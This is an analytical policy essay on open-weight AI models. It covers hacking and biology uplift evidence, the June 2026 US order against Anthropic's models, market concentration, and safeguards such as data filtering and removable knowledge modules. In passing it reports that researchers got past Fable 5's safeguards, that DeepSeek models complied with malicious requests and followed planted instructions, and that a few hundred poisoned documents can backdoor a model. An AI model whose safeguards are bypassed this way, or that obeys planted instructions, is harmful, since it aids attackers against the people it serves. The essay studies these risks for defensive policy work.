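Keeping the weights private did not protect Hugging Face, because the danger came from the developer's own tests. But the incident doesn't show that open models are safer. If an equally capable model had been open, other people could have used it to attack companies on purpose, and nobody could have switched off every copy.

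### Claims about GLM-5.3

Z.ai's main evidence that its models help defenders is the 2,436 flaws they found in 269 software projects. If maintainers repair even a few hundred serious ones, many people will be safer. But each possible flaw still has to be confirmed and repaired. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian company Noze, cites the creators of the CyberGym test, who confirmed nine previously unknown flaws among 759 crashes that AI agents had triggered in real programs. Several crashes can have the same cause, and some have no effect on security. Z.ai may already have removed duplicates and false alarms, so its list could be much more reliable.

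Z.ai also wrote on its *GLM-5.3* page that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. The improvement over GLM-5.2 was largest in the later stages of an attack, and scores for building working attacks more than doubled. This should worry defenders because, while knowing about a flaw can help someone repair it or exploit it, a working attack is mostly useful to attackers. Defenders do sometimes build one to find out which repairs are urgent.

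In Anthropic's September report, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious people, partly because its safeguards were weak. They also accepted that it could help defenders. In one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about two known browser flaws to build a working attack. According to Kumari, this took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40.

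The low price matters because it reduces the time and skill an attacker needs to exploit a flaw after it becomes public. Skilled attackers could already build such attacks, but they had to choose their targets more carefully when each attack took a lot of work. Defenders can save money with the same model, but saving money on writing a repair does little for a hospital that can't install it until its equipment is not in use.

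Z.ai and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in these claims, though tests by Irregular and CAISI support their shared view that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. None of these tests took place on a real victim's network, so they don't measure how much harm the model has caused.

### Attacks outside tests

Confirmed harm from open-weight models is much harder to find. *GLM-5.3*, by the hosting company Donweb, summarises an argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. He says that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

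He has a point about predictions of immediate disaster. But the absence of public cases is weak evidence that nobody has used GLM-5.3 in an attack, because the developer gets no records when someone runs the model on a private computer. Hugging Face studied its intruders' actions closely and still couldn't tell which model was behind them. Suppose criminals had used GLM-5.3 in ten serious attacks, and investigators had a 10% chance of publicly tracing each one to the model. There would be a 35% chance that they had traced none.

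This also biases comparisons between open and closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic can search their records for misuse and announce what they find, while the publisher of an open model usually can't. Lists of confirmed AI attacks will therefore tend to overrepresent closed models, even if criminals use both kinds equally.

The attack on Taiwan's government with open-source AI agents may be a case of harm from open weights, but the public description leaves some doubt. An agent is a program that gives a model tools and instructions, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model. To count the attack as one, investigators would have to know which model the agents used.

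Criminals are at least interested in open models. In June a security consultant told Axios that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's safeguards (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). A source at the security company Armadin said the model could help intruders adapt an attack after they had broken in. Security companies make money when people fear hackers, and forum discussions don't establish that anyone has carried out an attack, so these remarks are better evidence of what criminals want to do than of what they have managed to do.

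### Beginners in a biology laboratory

A hacker can often use a model for most of an attack, but making a pathogen also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. It is therefore risky to infer danger from a model's score on biology questions. In 2026 the research organisation Active Site reported a randomised trial that tested people instead. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that stood in for steps in producing a virus, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone.

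Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate.

There were so few successes that AI might have reduced the success rate by four-fifths, made no difference, or nearly tripled it. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test.

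The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Active Site combined the data and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that these models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

The participants used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. They were also novices, who may have been below Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. A trained biologist who lacks one particular skill might get more out of a model than someone who has never worked in a laboratory. There are fewer such biologists than novices, but a larger share of them could use good advice.

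### OpenAI's worst-case test

In a 2025 study, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks, then tested the model instead of people. The researchers trained one version on biological tasks related to creating a threat and let it search the web, and they trained another on hacking puzzles.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models.

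This was a better test than counting how often an unaltered model refuses to help, since an attacker would probably remove the refusals. But OpenAI chose the training and judged the result, so a more skilled attacker might have got more out of the model. The study also did not measure whether people could follow the model's advice in a laboratory. Its conclusion applies only to gpt-oss, so a developer would have to repeat the test for each of the much more capable open models that followed.

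In 2026, Anthropic researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and found that the model kept most of its normal abilities. Their work partly resembles OpenAI's, but it doesn't update OpenAI's biological findings because they were studying hacking and worked on the model after its release.

### Why time favours a biological attacker

Dario Amodei argues that attackers could weaponise a virus long before vaccines reached everyone. If both sides had the same model, defenders would still need more time, because most of their work takes place in clinics, factories and warehouses.

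Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later, so faster design would have saved only a day or two. No Western government authorised a Covid vaccine until December, after large trials. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. AI might shorten trials and manufacturing as well, but probably not to a few weeks.

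An outbreak can grow very fast in that time. If infections double every week, 100 infections become about 100 million in 20 weeks unless something slows them down. Some viruses are also hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine after decades of research.

The best reply is that defenders can start work before an attack. As Toner suggests, they can screen DNA orders and stockpile masks. Masks and cleaner indoor air can reduce infections even if nobody has identified the germ. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, measures that prevent more than two-thirds of infections make the outbreak shrink. An attacker still has to obtain materials and do difficult practical work, so defenders have several chances to stop an attack before it starts.

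This is a persuasive argument for building those defences, but a weaker one for publishing a model that could help make a pathogen. Masks work equally well whether the model's weights are open or closed, and most countries have prepared far less than they need to. Vaccine developers and public health laboratories are also easier to identify than the many volunteers who maintain free software, so the model's developer could give them access without publishing the weights.

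Supporters of open models can point out that closed models refused to help Hugging Face, even though it was also easy to identify. A laboratory in a poor country might have the same trouble during an outbreak, so developers who want to withhold a biological capability should approve such laboratories beforehand. Some biological information also does far more good when everyone has it. Because the Covid sequence was available to everyone, vaccine developers around the world could start work at once.

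### The balance for each danger

The evidence supports different judgments about different uses of the same model:

| Danger | How quickly defenders can respond | Severity and chance of recovery | Who probably gains more from open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking of well-maintained systems | Days or weeks | Often expensive, but victims can usually restore their systems | Uncertain, with defenders favoured if they get the model first |
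| Hacking of old or neglected systems | Months or years | Can interrupt hospitals or power supplies, and some harm is permanent | Attackers |
| Fraud and impersonation | Slowly, because people have to change their habits | Usually limited for each victim, with money sometimes recoverable | Attackers |
| An engineered pandemic | Months or years, unless defences are already in place | Possibly millions of deaths, which nobody can reverse | Attackers, if the model gives them substantial help |

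For hacking, the best policy at present is probably to give defenders a short head start and help the slowest of them fix their systems. Nobody has shown that open models have so far caused more harm than they have prevented. If this policy turns out to be wrong, society can also recover from most hacking, although it can't recall a model once it has been released.

Better records could change this judgment. If software makers published how many AI-discovered flaws they had repaired on users' machines, and investigators recorded which models attackers used, researchers could compare the repairs with the attacks. A rise in successful attacks on systems whose owners install updates promptly would be a strong reason to withhold such models for longer. If serious attacks fell after a model's release while it found thousands of flaws, the case for openness would be much stronger.

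In biology, waiting for a clear record of harm could mean waiting for a catastrophe. That gives developers more reason to withhold a model that might substantially help attackers, even though Active Site's trial found no clear benefit from earlier models. A larger trial of current models, including people with some laboratory training, would be especially useful. It would need about 640 participants, roughly four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. If it found little or no benefit, developers would have a much better reason to publish comparable models.

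## Whether open weights in fact spread power

Many supporters of open models accept some extra hacking and fraud to keep a few companies and governments from gaining too much control. This reasoning holds only if publishing weights weakens those companies and governments. Publishing weights has clearly weakened AI sellers' hold over their customers, but there is much less evidence that it limits what a company or government can do with its own best model.

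### What publication leaves in a few hands

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known objection in a 2023 working paper, *Open (for Business)*, and again in *Nature* in 2024. They argue that people expect open AI to do what open-source software did, although the two need very different resources. A programmer with a laptop can improve a text editor and share it. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, they write that AI relies on "specialized and costly resources", which a few large technology companies hold.

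Widder, Whittaker and West accept that people can inspect, reuse and adapt open models to some extent. But the companies that dominate AI still have the customers and most of the computing power, data and paid labour. Publishing a model can even strengthen a company, because outsiders improve the model for free and get used to the company's tools, and the company can point to its openness when it asks for lighter regulation. The three conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. Chatham House, which wants AI decentralised, concedes part of this when it calls creating new models "prohibitively expensive", though it adds that adapting an existing one often costs much less.

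The largest open models of 2026 support the objection. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes even when compressed. Six Nvidia chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each would be enough to hold the weights, but the model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so eight is a more realistic minimum. Northflank, which sells hosting for such models, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more for a full service. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, eight would cost $320,000 and 64 about $2.6 million, before electricity and engineers. A university or a bank could afford that, but a rural clinic could not. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the largest technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at roughly $725 billion, about 280,000 times the price of those 64 chips.

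The objection looks weaker for training. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest training runs behind released Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 calculations. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* gives a figure five times as high for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Yet Chinese open models have stayed within months of the leaders. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai says it trained its GLM-5 models on roughly 100,000 Huawei chips and none from Nvidia. If so, even Nvidia's control of the hardware is incomplete. More companies can make a good model than the objection suggests, but ordinary members of the public can't obtain 100,000 chips.

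### What customers and researchers gain

The effect on prices is the easiest to see. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. In June 2026 Z.ai charged $4.40 for a million tokens of output from GLM-5.2. Anthropic charged $25 for Opus 4.8 and $50 for Fable 5, its best public model. On a test of long office projects, Fable 5 cost an average of $31 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $2.40.

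Openness is only one reason for the difference. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, also cite cheaper training, partly through distillation, and a wish to undermine the revenue of American laboratories. A company with that aim might sell cheaply for a while and then raise its prices, but it can't raise them very far if the weights are public. As the Manhattan Institute explains, any company with servers can offer the same model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Customers of a cheap closed model don't have this protection.

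Open models have not made the best closed models cheap. Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8. So far, open models have mainly given customers a much cheaper second choice.

Many developers have adopted open models. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face by March 2026. Luong works for a commission that advises the American Congress on China and has no models to sell. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese open models accounted for 1.2% of the text processed through OpenRouter in late 2024, and that Chinese laboratories accounted for more than 45% by April 2026. OpenRouter's customers use it partly because it makes switching models easy, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a bank with a three-year contract would do. It does show that customers who can switch easily often will. Licences also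 help, since 81% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion parameters come with very permissive terms, compared with 29% of American ones.

Customers can also keep their data on their own machines, as Hugging Face did when it analysed its attack logs in July. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, gives open weights eight out of ten both for control over where data is kept and for control over who operates the system. These scores are only the firm's opinions, and it assumes that the customer has the staff to run a model.

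Open weights give researchers a more durable benefit, because they can repeat a test on the same model years later. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned topics such as Tibet, even if the topic had nothing to do with the task. Anyone who doubts this finding can rerun the test on the same weights. Outsiders can also test a closed model, but its developer can change the model between tests or cancel a critic's account.

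### How a short lead can still give power

Open models trail closed ones by roughly four months on average. Most customers can wait that long. The delay may matter more to rival developers, because the leader can use its best model for its own research before anyone else has one as good.

A rival can stay the same number of months behind a leading developer while the gap in their research doubles. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, and its newest model doubles the speed of its research. The rival needs four months to build or download a model as good. In that time the leader does eight months' work at the old pace and the rival does four, so the gap grows from four months' work to eight. If the rival's research then doubles in speed too, it needs four months to cover that distance, so its lag in months is unchanged.

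The rival keeps up even to this extent only if it can run the model as widely as the leader does. A developer with 640,000 suitable chips could run a large model on 10,000 clusters of 64. A university with one such cluster has exactly the same weights and can do one ten-thousandth of the work. If the rival has too few chips to speed up its research at all, the gap keeps growing:

| The rival's position | Gap at the start | After 4 months | After 12 months |
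|---|---|---|---|
| Gets an equal model and has enough chips | 4 months' work | 8 | 8 |
| Gets an equal model but has too few chips | 4 months' work | 8 | 16 |

The doubling is an invented figure. A better model might speed up AI research much less, because research also depends on experiments that compete for the same chips, and new ideas may get harder to find. If it didn't speed up research at all, the gap would stay at four months' work. But the arithmetic shows why a short measured lag offers little reassurance about the danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups*, where one developer pulls far ahead once AI does most AI research.

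A lead can also matter because some advantages outlast it. A state that can find security flaws its rivals can't yet find may break into their networks during those few months and still have access after they catch up.

### What a close follower prevents

The best reply is that a leader with a close follower can't demand much. A customer who could use GLM-5.2 for $2.40 a task will pay $31 for Fable 5 only if the better result is worth at least $28.60 more. In general, a leader can charge at most the price of the open model plus the extra value its own model provides. If a task is worth $100 when the best model does it and $90 when the open one does, the leader can charge up to $12.40. If there were no alternative, it could charge nearly $100.

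The same reasoning applies when a government threatens to cut off a foreign ministry's AI service. The ministry would lose only the advantage of that service over the next best one, plus the effort of switching. The threat is fairly weak if the ministry has already tested an open model on its own machines. But a free download won't help much in the short term if the ministry has built all its software around one company's service and employs nobody who can run anything else.

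A close follower gives less protection when a small advantage decides the outcome, as it might in a battle or an auction. It also does little to restrain a leader that has stopped selling access to its best model. If a company instead uses that model to trade shares or design weapons, customers have no payments to withhold. A close follower therefore protects people from being overcharged or cut off much better than it protects them from being overpowered.

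### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the American government ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using either version.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

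Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, and the government's evidence is not public, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

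The legal basis was new. American export law had previously limited who could receive sensitive technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stretched it to cover the mere use of a model.

The next day, Z.ai gave subscribers to its programming service access to GLM-5.2, and it published the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The model's description, reproduced on Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* page, promised "no regional limits". Graylin and Rosenwasser think the timing was no coincidence. They say the same of Rio de Janeiro's city government, which published a model built on Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana, which advertised its new model as free of "the risk of export controls". Z.ai may well have chosen the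 date or the wording to suit the news, but it must have started training GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters, before the news broke.

Tom's Hardware's own figures cast doubt on its claim that GLM-5.2 was now the most capable model many people outside the United States could legally use. Opus 4.8 was still on sale, and it scored 1,356 on the test of long office projects, against 1,266 for GLM-5.2 and 1,587 for Fable 5. If these are ordinary Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, people would prefer Opus 4.8's work to GLM-5.2's about 63% of the time, and Fable 5's to GLM-5.2's about 86% of the time. Foreign customers had lost Fable 5, which was clearly better, but they still had a closed model at least as good as the free GLM-5.2 for this kind of work.

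The government relented in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Under pressure from the same officials, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. On 30 June the Commerce Department fully lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline.

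In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

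People who depend on closed models learned that one government could cut off their access within hours and without a public explanation. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch". The order would not have affected a company with its own copy of an open model. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) describes improvised decisions about access as an obstacle to American efforts to sell AI to allies. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the loss of trust to last, but their examples come largely from organisations that offer alternatives to American closed models. Chinese models' share of OpenRouter was rising long before June, so a later increase can't show how many customers left because of the order.

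The order had no effect on Kimi K2.7 or GLM-5.2, so if Anthropic is right about the Amazon report, foreign hackers could get the same help from a Chinese model throughout those 19 days. But they lost the chance to look for a more serious way around Fable 5's safeguards, which might have given them abilities that no open model yet had. The government also obtained a stronger filter and several promises from Anthropic. It could not have withdrawn the models if their weights had been public.

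### Dependence on the publishers of open weights

A customer who switches from Anthropic to Qwen relies on Alibaba instead. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europeans that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. The new dependency is milder in an important way, since Alibaba can't switch off a saved copy. But Alibaba decided how to train the model and will decide whether to publish the next one.

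Choices made in training stay with a model after people download it. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did, even when people ran downloaded copies. A publisher could also plant a hidden instruction in a model. Researchers at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute showed that as few as 250 doctored documents in the training data can be enough. The Manhattan Institute, which wants American companies to publish more models, says there is no public evidence that a state has planted such an instruction in a Chinese model. Users would find it hard to check whether a model contains one.

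The choice of base models has also narrowed. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the technology investor Sequoia Capital, cites a report in which the share of new adaptations of open models built on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and Qwen's share alone gives 4,761. Alibaba still has much less power than a company with 69% of a normal market, because adaptations aren't sales and developers can start from a different model at any time. But some of the apparent alternatives are also built on Qwen, including Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, and Sequoia says some Western laboratories use Chinese models to produce training data for their own.

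Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai compete with one another, which would be reassuring if each decided independently whether to keep publishing weights. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. The chance that all five stop is 1 in 100,000 if they decide independently, but 1 in 10 if one government decides for all of them and has the same 10% chance of telling them to stop.

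The Chinese government has at least considered restricting open weights. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including a ban on public release. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from CNAS, a research organisation in Washington, describes the meeting and predicts that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models improve. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls that would require a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS interpreted the draft as a potential shift away from open weights.

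The draft covers any model that has at least two trillion parameters, was trained with at least 10^26 calculations, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models that meet the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3, and none that meet the training threshold. Weights already public would be exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish their next models quickly. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that open-source exports would get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licences. Colville says the main question is whether these licences will be little more than extra paperwork or a new means of control.

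A sudden closure is far from certain. Webster notes that observers had predicted one since January 2025, while Chinese developers kept publishing. But a licence the government grants automatically this year can become a real obstacle next year, and foreign users would have no say in the change. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds no guarantee that Beijing's support for open models will continue.

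An earlier Chinese export suggests how hard it can be to switch suppliers. Lawfare compares open weights with the cheap equipment that Chinese companies supplied for telephone networks abroad. Ethiopia came to rely on one of these companies, and it took years and a second Chinese supplier for the country to recover some bargaining power. Switching from an open model such as Qwen should be easier, because the customer owns no equipment that works only with that model, but it would still have to repeat its tests and adapt its software.

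If Chinese developers stopped publishing tomorrow, a four-month lag would grow to sixteen months after a year unless somebody else published a better model. Amazon or Mistral might, though they would first have to catch up with the best existing Chinese open models.

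## Controls on open models and on the holders of closed ones

Many controls that reduce the misuse of AI give more power to whoever applies them. If a government stops a company from publishing a model, criminals may have to wait longer for one like it, but the company and the government still have theirs. A good set of controls therefore has to limit the owners of closed models as well as the users of open ones.

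### Filtering the training data

A developer can make an open model less dangerous by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for biological knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what someone would need for a biological weapon.

A program first searched every document for a list of specialist terms. About 92% of the documents had too few of these terms to cause concern. The strictest filter removed the rest. A gentler one passed some of the rest to a small language model trained on experts' examples to distinguish worrying biology from ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

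The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and gave them multiple-choice questions. On the original set, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% by chance, so they dropped many of the guessable questions. They also tested the models without showing them the choices. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On other subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

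O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing biology knowledge through further training. The filtered models largely resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. By contrast, researchers have removed the other kinds of safeguard that developers build into a model's weights, usually within a few hundred steps.

Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost less than $140 at an assumed $4 per chip per hour, and an attacker could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material is harder to get than computing time. The collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost its creators more than $200,000, which a state could afford but many amateurs could not.

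A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers gave filtered models a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, the models did well. Adding a second defence after training helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the summary. An attacker who can already find the right paper gains less from the model, though the model may still help him understand the paper.

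Newer research suggests that developers can improve on filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data and repeatedly adjusted the model to predict such text less well. To restore the lost ability in a model of one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Medicine was again a stand-in, and the largest open models have more than a thousand times as many parameters.

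Filtering is probably less useful against hacking. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), nobody yet knows whether it can remove hacking ability, which is closely tied to useful skills such as defending a network. Researchers also don't know how often a large model can work out dangerous facts from harmless text. Bengio and colleagues add that filtering seems to work better on a broad subject than on a narrow behaviour.

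Some developers already filter their training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines how well such filtering survives retraining, which nobody had tested for biological models. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biology from the data for gpt-oss, but a researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) called AI companies "incredibly secretive" about their methods. An outside auditor could check such claims.

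### Removable knowledge

A filtered model is missing the same knowledge whether a vaccine laboratory or a terrorist uses it. The developer could train a second, unfiltered model for the laboratory, but training a leading model twice is very expensive.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The method adds a small module to each layer of the model for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on virology, it uses its general knowledge to predict the next word, but the training mostly changes only the virology modules. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in those modules, which the developer can later delete. With four subjects, one training run can produce 16 models, because the developer can keep or delete each subject's modules.

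The researchers tried this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a module removed its knowledge almost as well as filtering would have, and the remaining model resisted harmful retraining about as well. When they removed the labels from half the training data, the modules separated dangerous knowledge better than filtering did, which is encouraging because developers rarely have accurate labels for all their data.

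The method also worked at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though Kimi K3 is 560 times the size of the largest model tested. Deleting a module set larger models back further relative to a model trained on everything, but they still knew more about the deleted subject than smaller ones did. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. Anthropic also acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with the rest for any method to separate.

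If the method works for hacking, a developer could publish a model without its cybersecurity module and give the full version to approved defenders. Criminals would get less help, but the developer would decide who counted as a defender and would keep a better model than the public had. Howard objected to restricted services for much the same reason.

### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators. These developers must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

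This exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", meaning they are so capable that their misuse or failure could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The largest training runs for released Chinese models took about twice that, so the open models that cause the most concern probably aren't exempt.

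Tse and colleagues write that developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against simulated attackers, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act let the European Commission begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and clear warnings to users when models are downloadable. A company that changes a model significantly can become legally responsible for the new version.

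The Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the market. That would work well for a hosted model, but it would not affect weights that people had already saved. The European rules will therefore do most to reduce misuse if developers find a problem early enough to change their release plans. Testing and documentation also cost money, which favours large companies, although the high threshold spares most small developers.

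### American policy

In early December 2026, the United States still had no federal law requiring developers to test a model before publishing its weights. CAISI's tests of Chinese open models inform users and officials but don't determine whether anyone may download the models.

According to the Manhattan Institute, CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely to follow instructions that an attacker had planted. Openness alone doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted planted instructions at least as well as every DeepSeek model. These findings matter most to companies choosing a model, because a determined criminal can remove the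 refusals from an American open model too.

A bill in Congress would make this kind of comparison routine. It would require the Commerce Department to promote American open models and publish assessments of leading models from "foreign adversaries", according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a statement from his office. The assessments would cover censorship, data security, safeguards against misuse and weapons-related threats. The statement does not suggest a ban on Chinese models.

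Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* accuses the bill's supporters of "blatant double standards". The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has an obvious interest, but the bill does have a weakness, because the same department would promote American models and judge their competitors. The department could answer the criticism by testing every model the same way and publishing its methods.

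The bill could reduce dependence on Chinese publishers, but it could increase misuse if officials promoted American models before anyone had tested them properly. Evans introduced it on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)*, and a House subcommittee approved it on 1 September. It does not appear to have gone further. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

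### Chinese policy

China's 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster points out that the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials evidently didn't consider the risks of releasing them unacceptable.

He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds. Even with a good model, a dissident would have to reach the public through platforms that check identities and monitor users. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason for a crackdown. He wrote this in August, two weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3 and two months before the Commerce Ministry proposed export licences for the most advanced weights.

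A national committee on cybersecurity standards has recommended that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, warn users of the risks and specify prohibited uses. These recommendations may help careful companies avoid accidents, but criminals can ignore them.

Strict licensing would make it harder for foreign criminals to get the best Chinese models. It would also let the Chinese government decide which foreigners could have them, while its own army and security services kept full access. People who mainly fear an authoritarian government having better AI than everyone else might worry more if China stopped publishing its models than if it continued.

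### Where export controls can work

Export controls do little once a model is public, because the developer no longer controls the weights and American rules generally don't cover published information. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work "at the right chokepoints". Governments have to target something that is still scarce or under someone's control, such as chips, chipmaking equipment, rented computing power or unpublished weights.

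Chips are probably the best of these to control, because officials can count them and a developer needs a great many. But American policy has been inconsistent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the H200, the chip it had permission to sell. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad until the department issued a rule against this on 16 November. In early December lawmakers were trying to add stricter limits to the annual defence bill.

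Chip controls can slow the development of both open and closed Chinese models, so they address fears of both a secret military model and misuse. They do little to stop someone from running a model that is already public and small enough for ordinary hardware. They also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic chipmakers, as Z.ai says it has done. If the controls work, the leading American companies will face weaker competition and have more power over their customers.

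Access to a hosted model is easier to control than access to an open one, as the order of June 2026 showed, but most of the people such controls cut off are honest customers. A government could reduce the harm to them by publishing its reasons for an order and letting a court review it quickly.

### Auditors and evaluators

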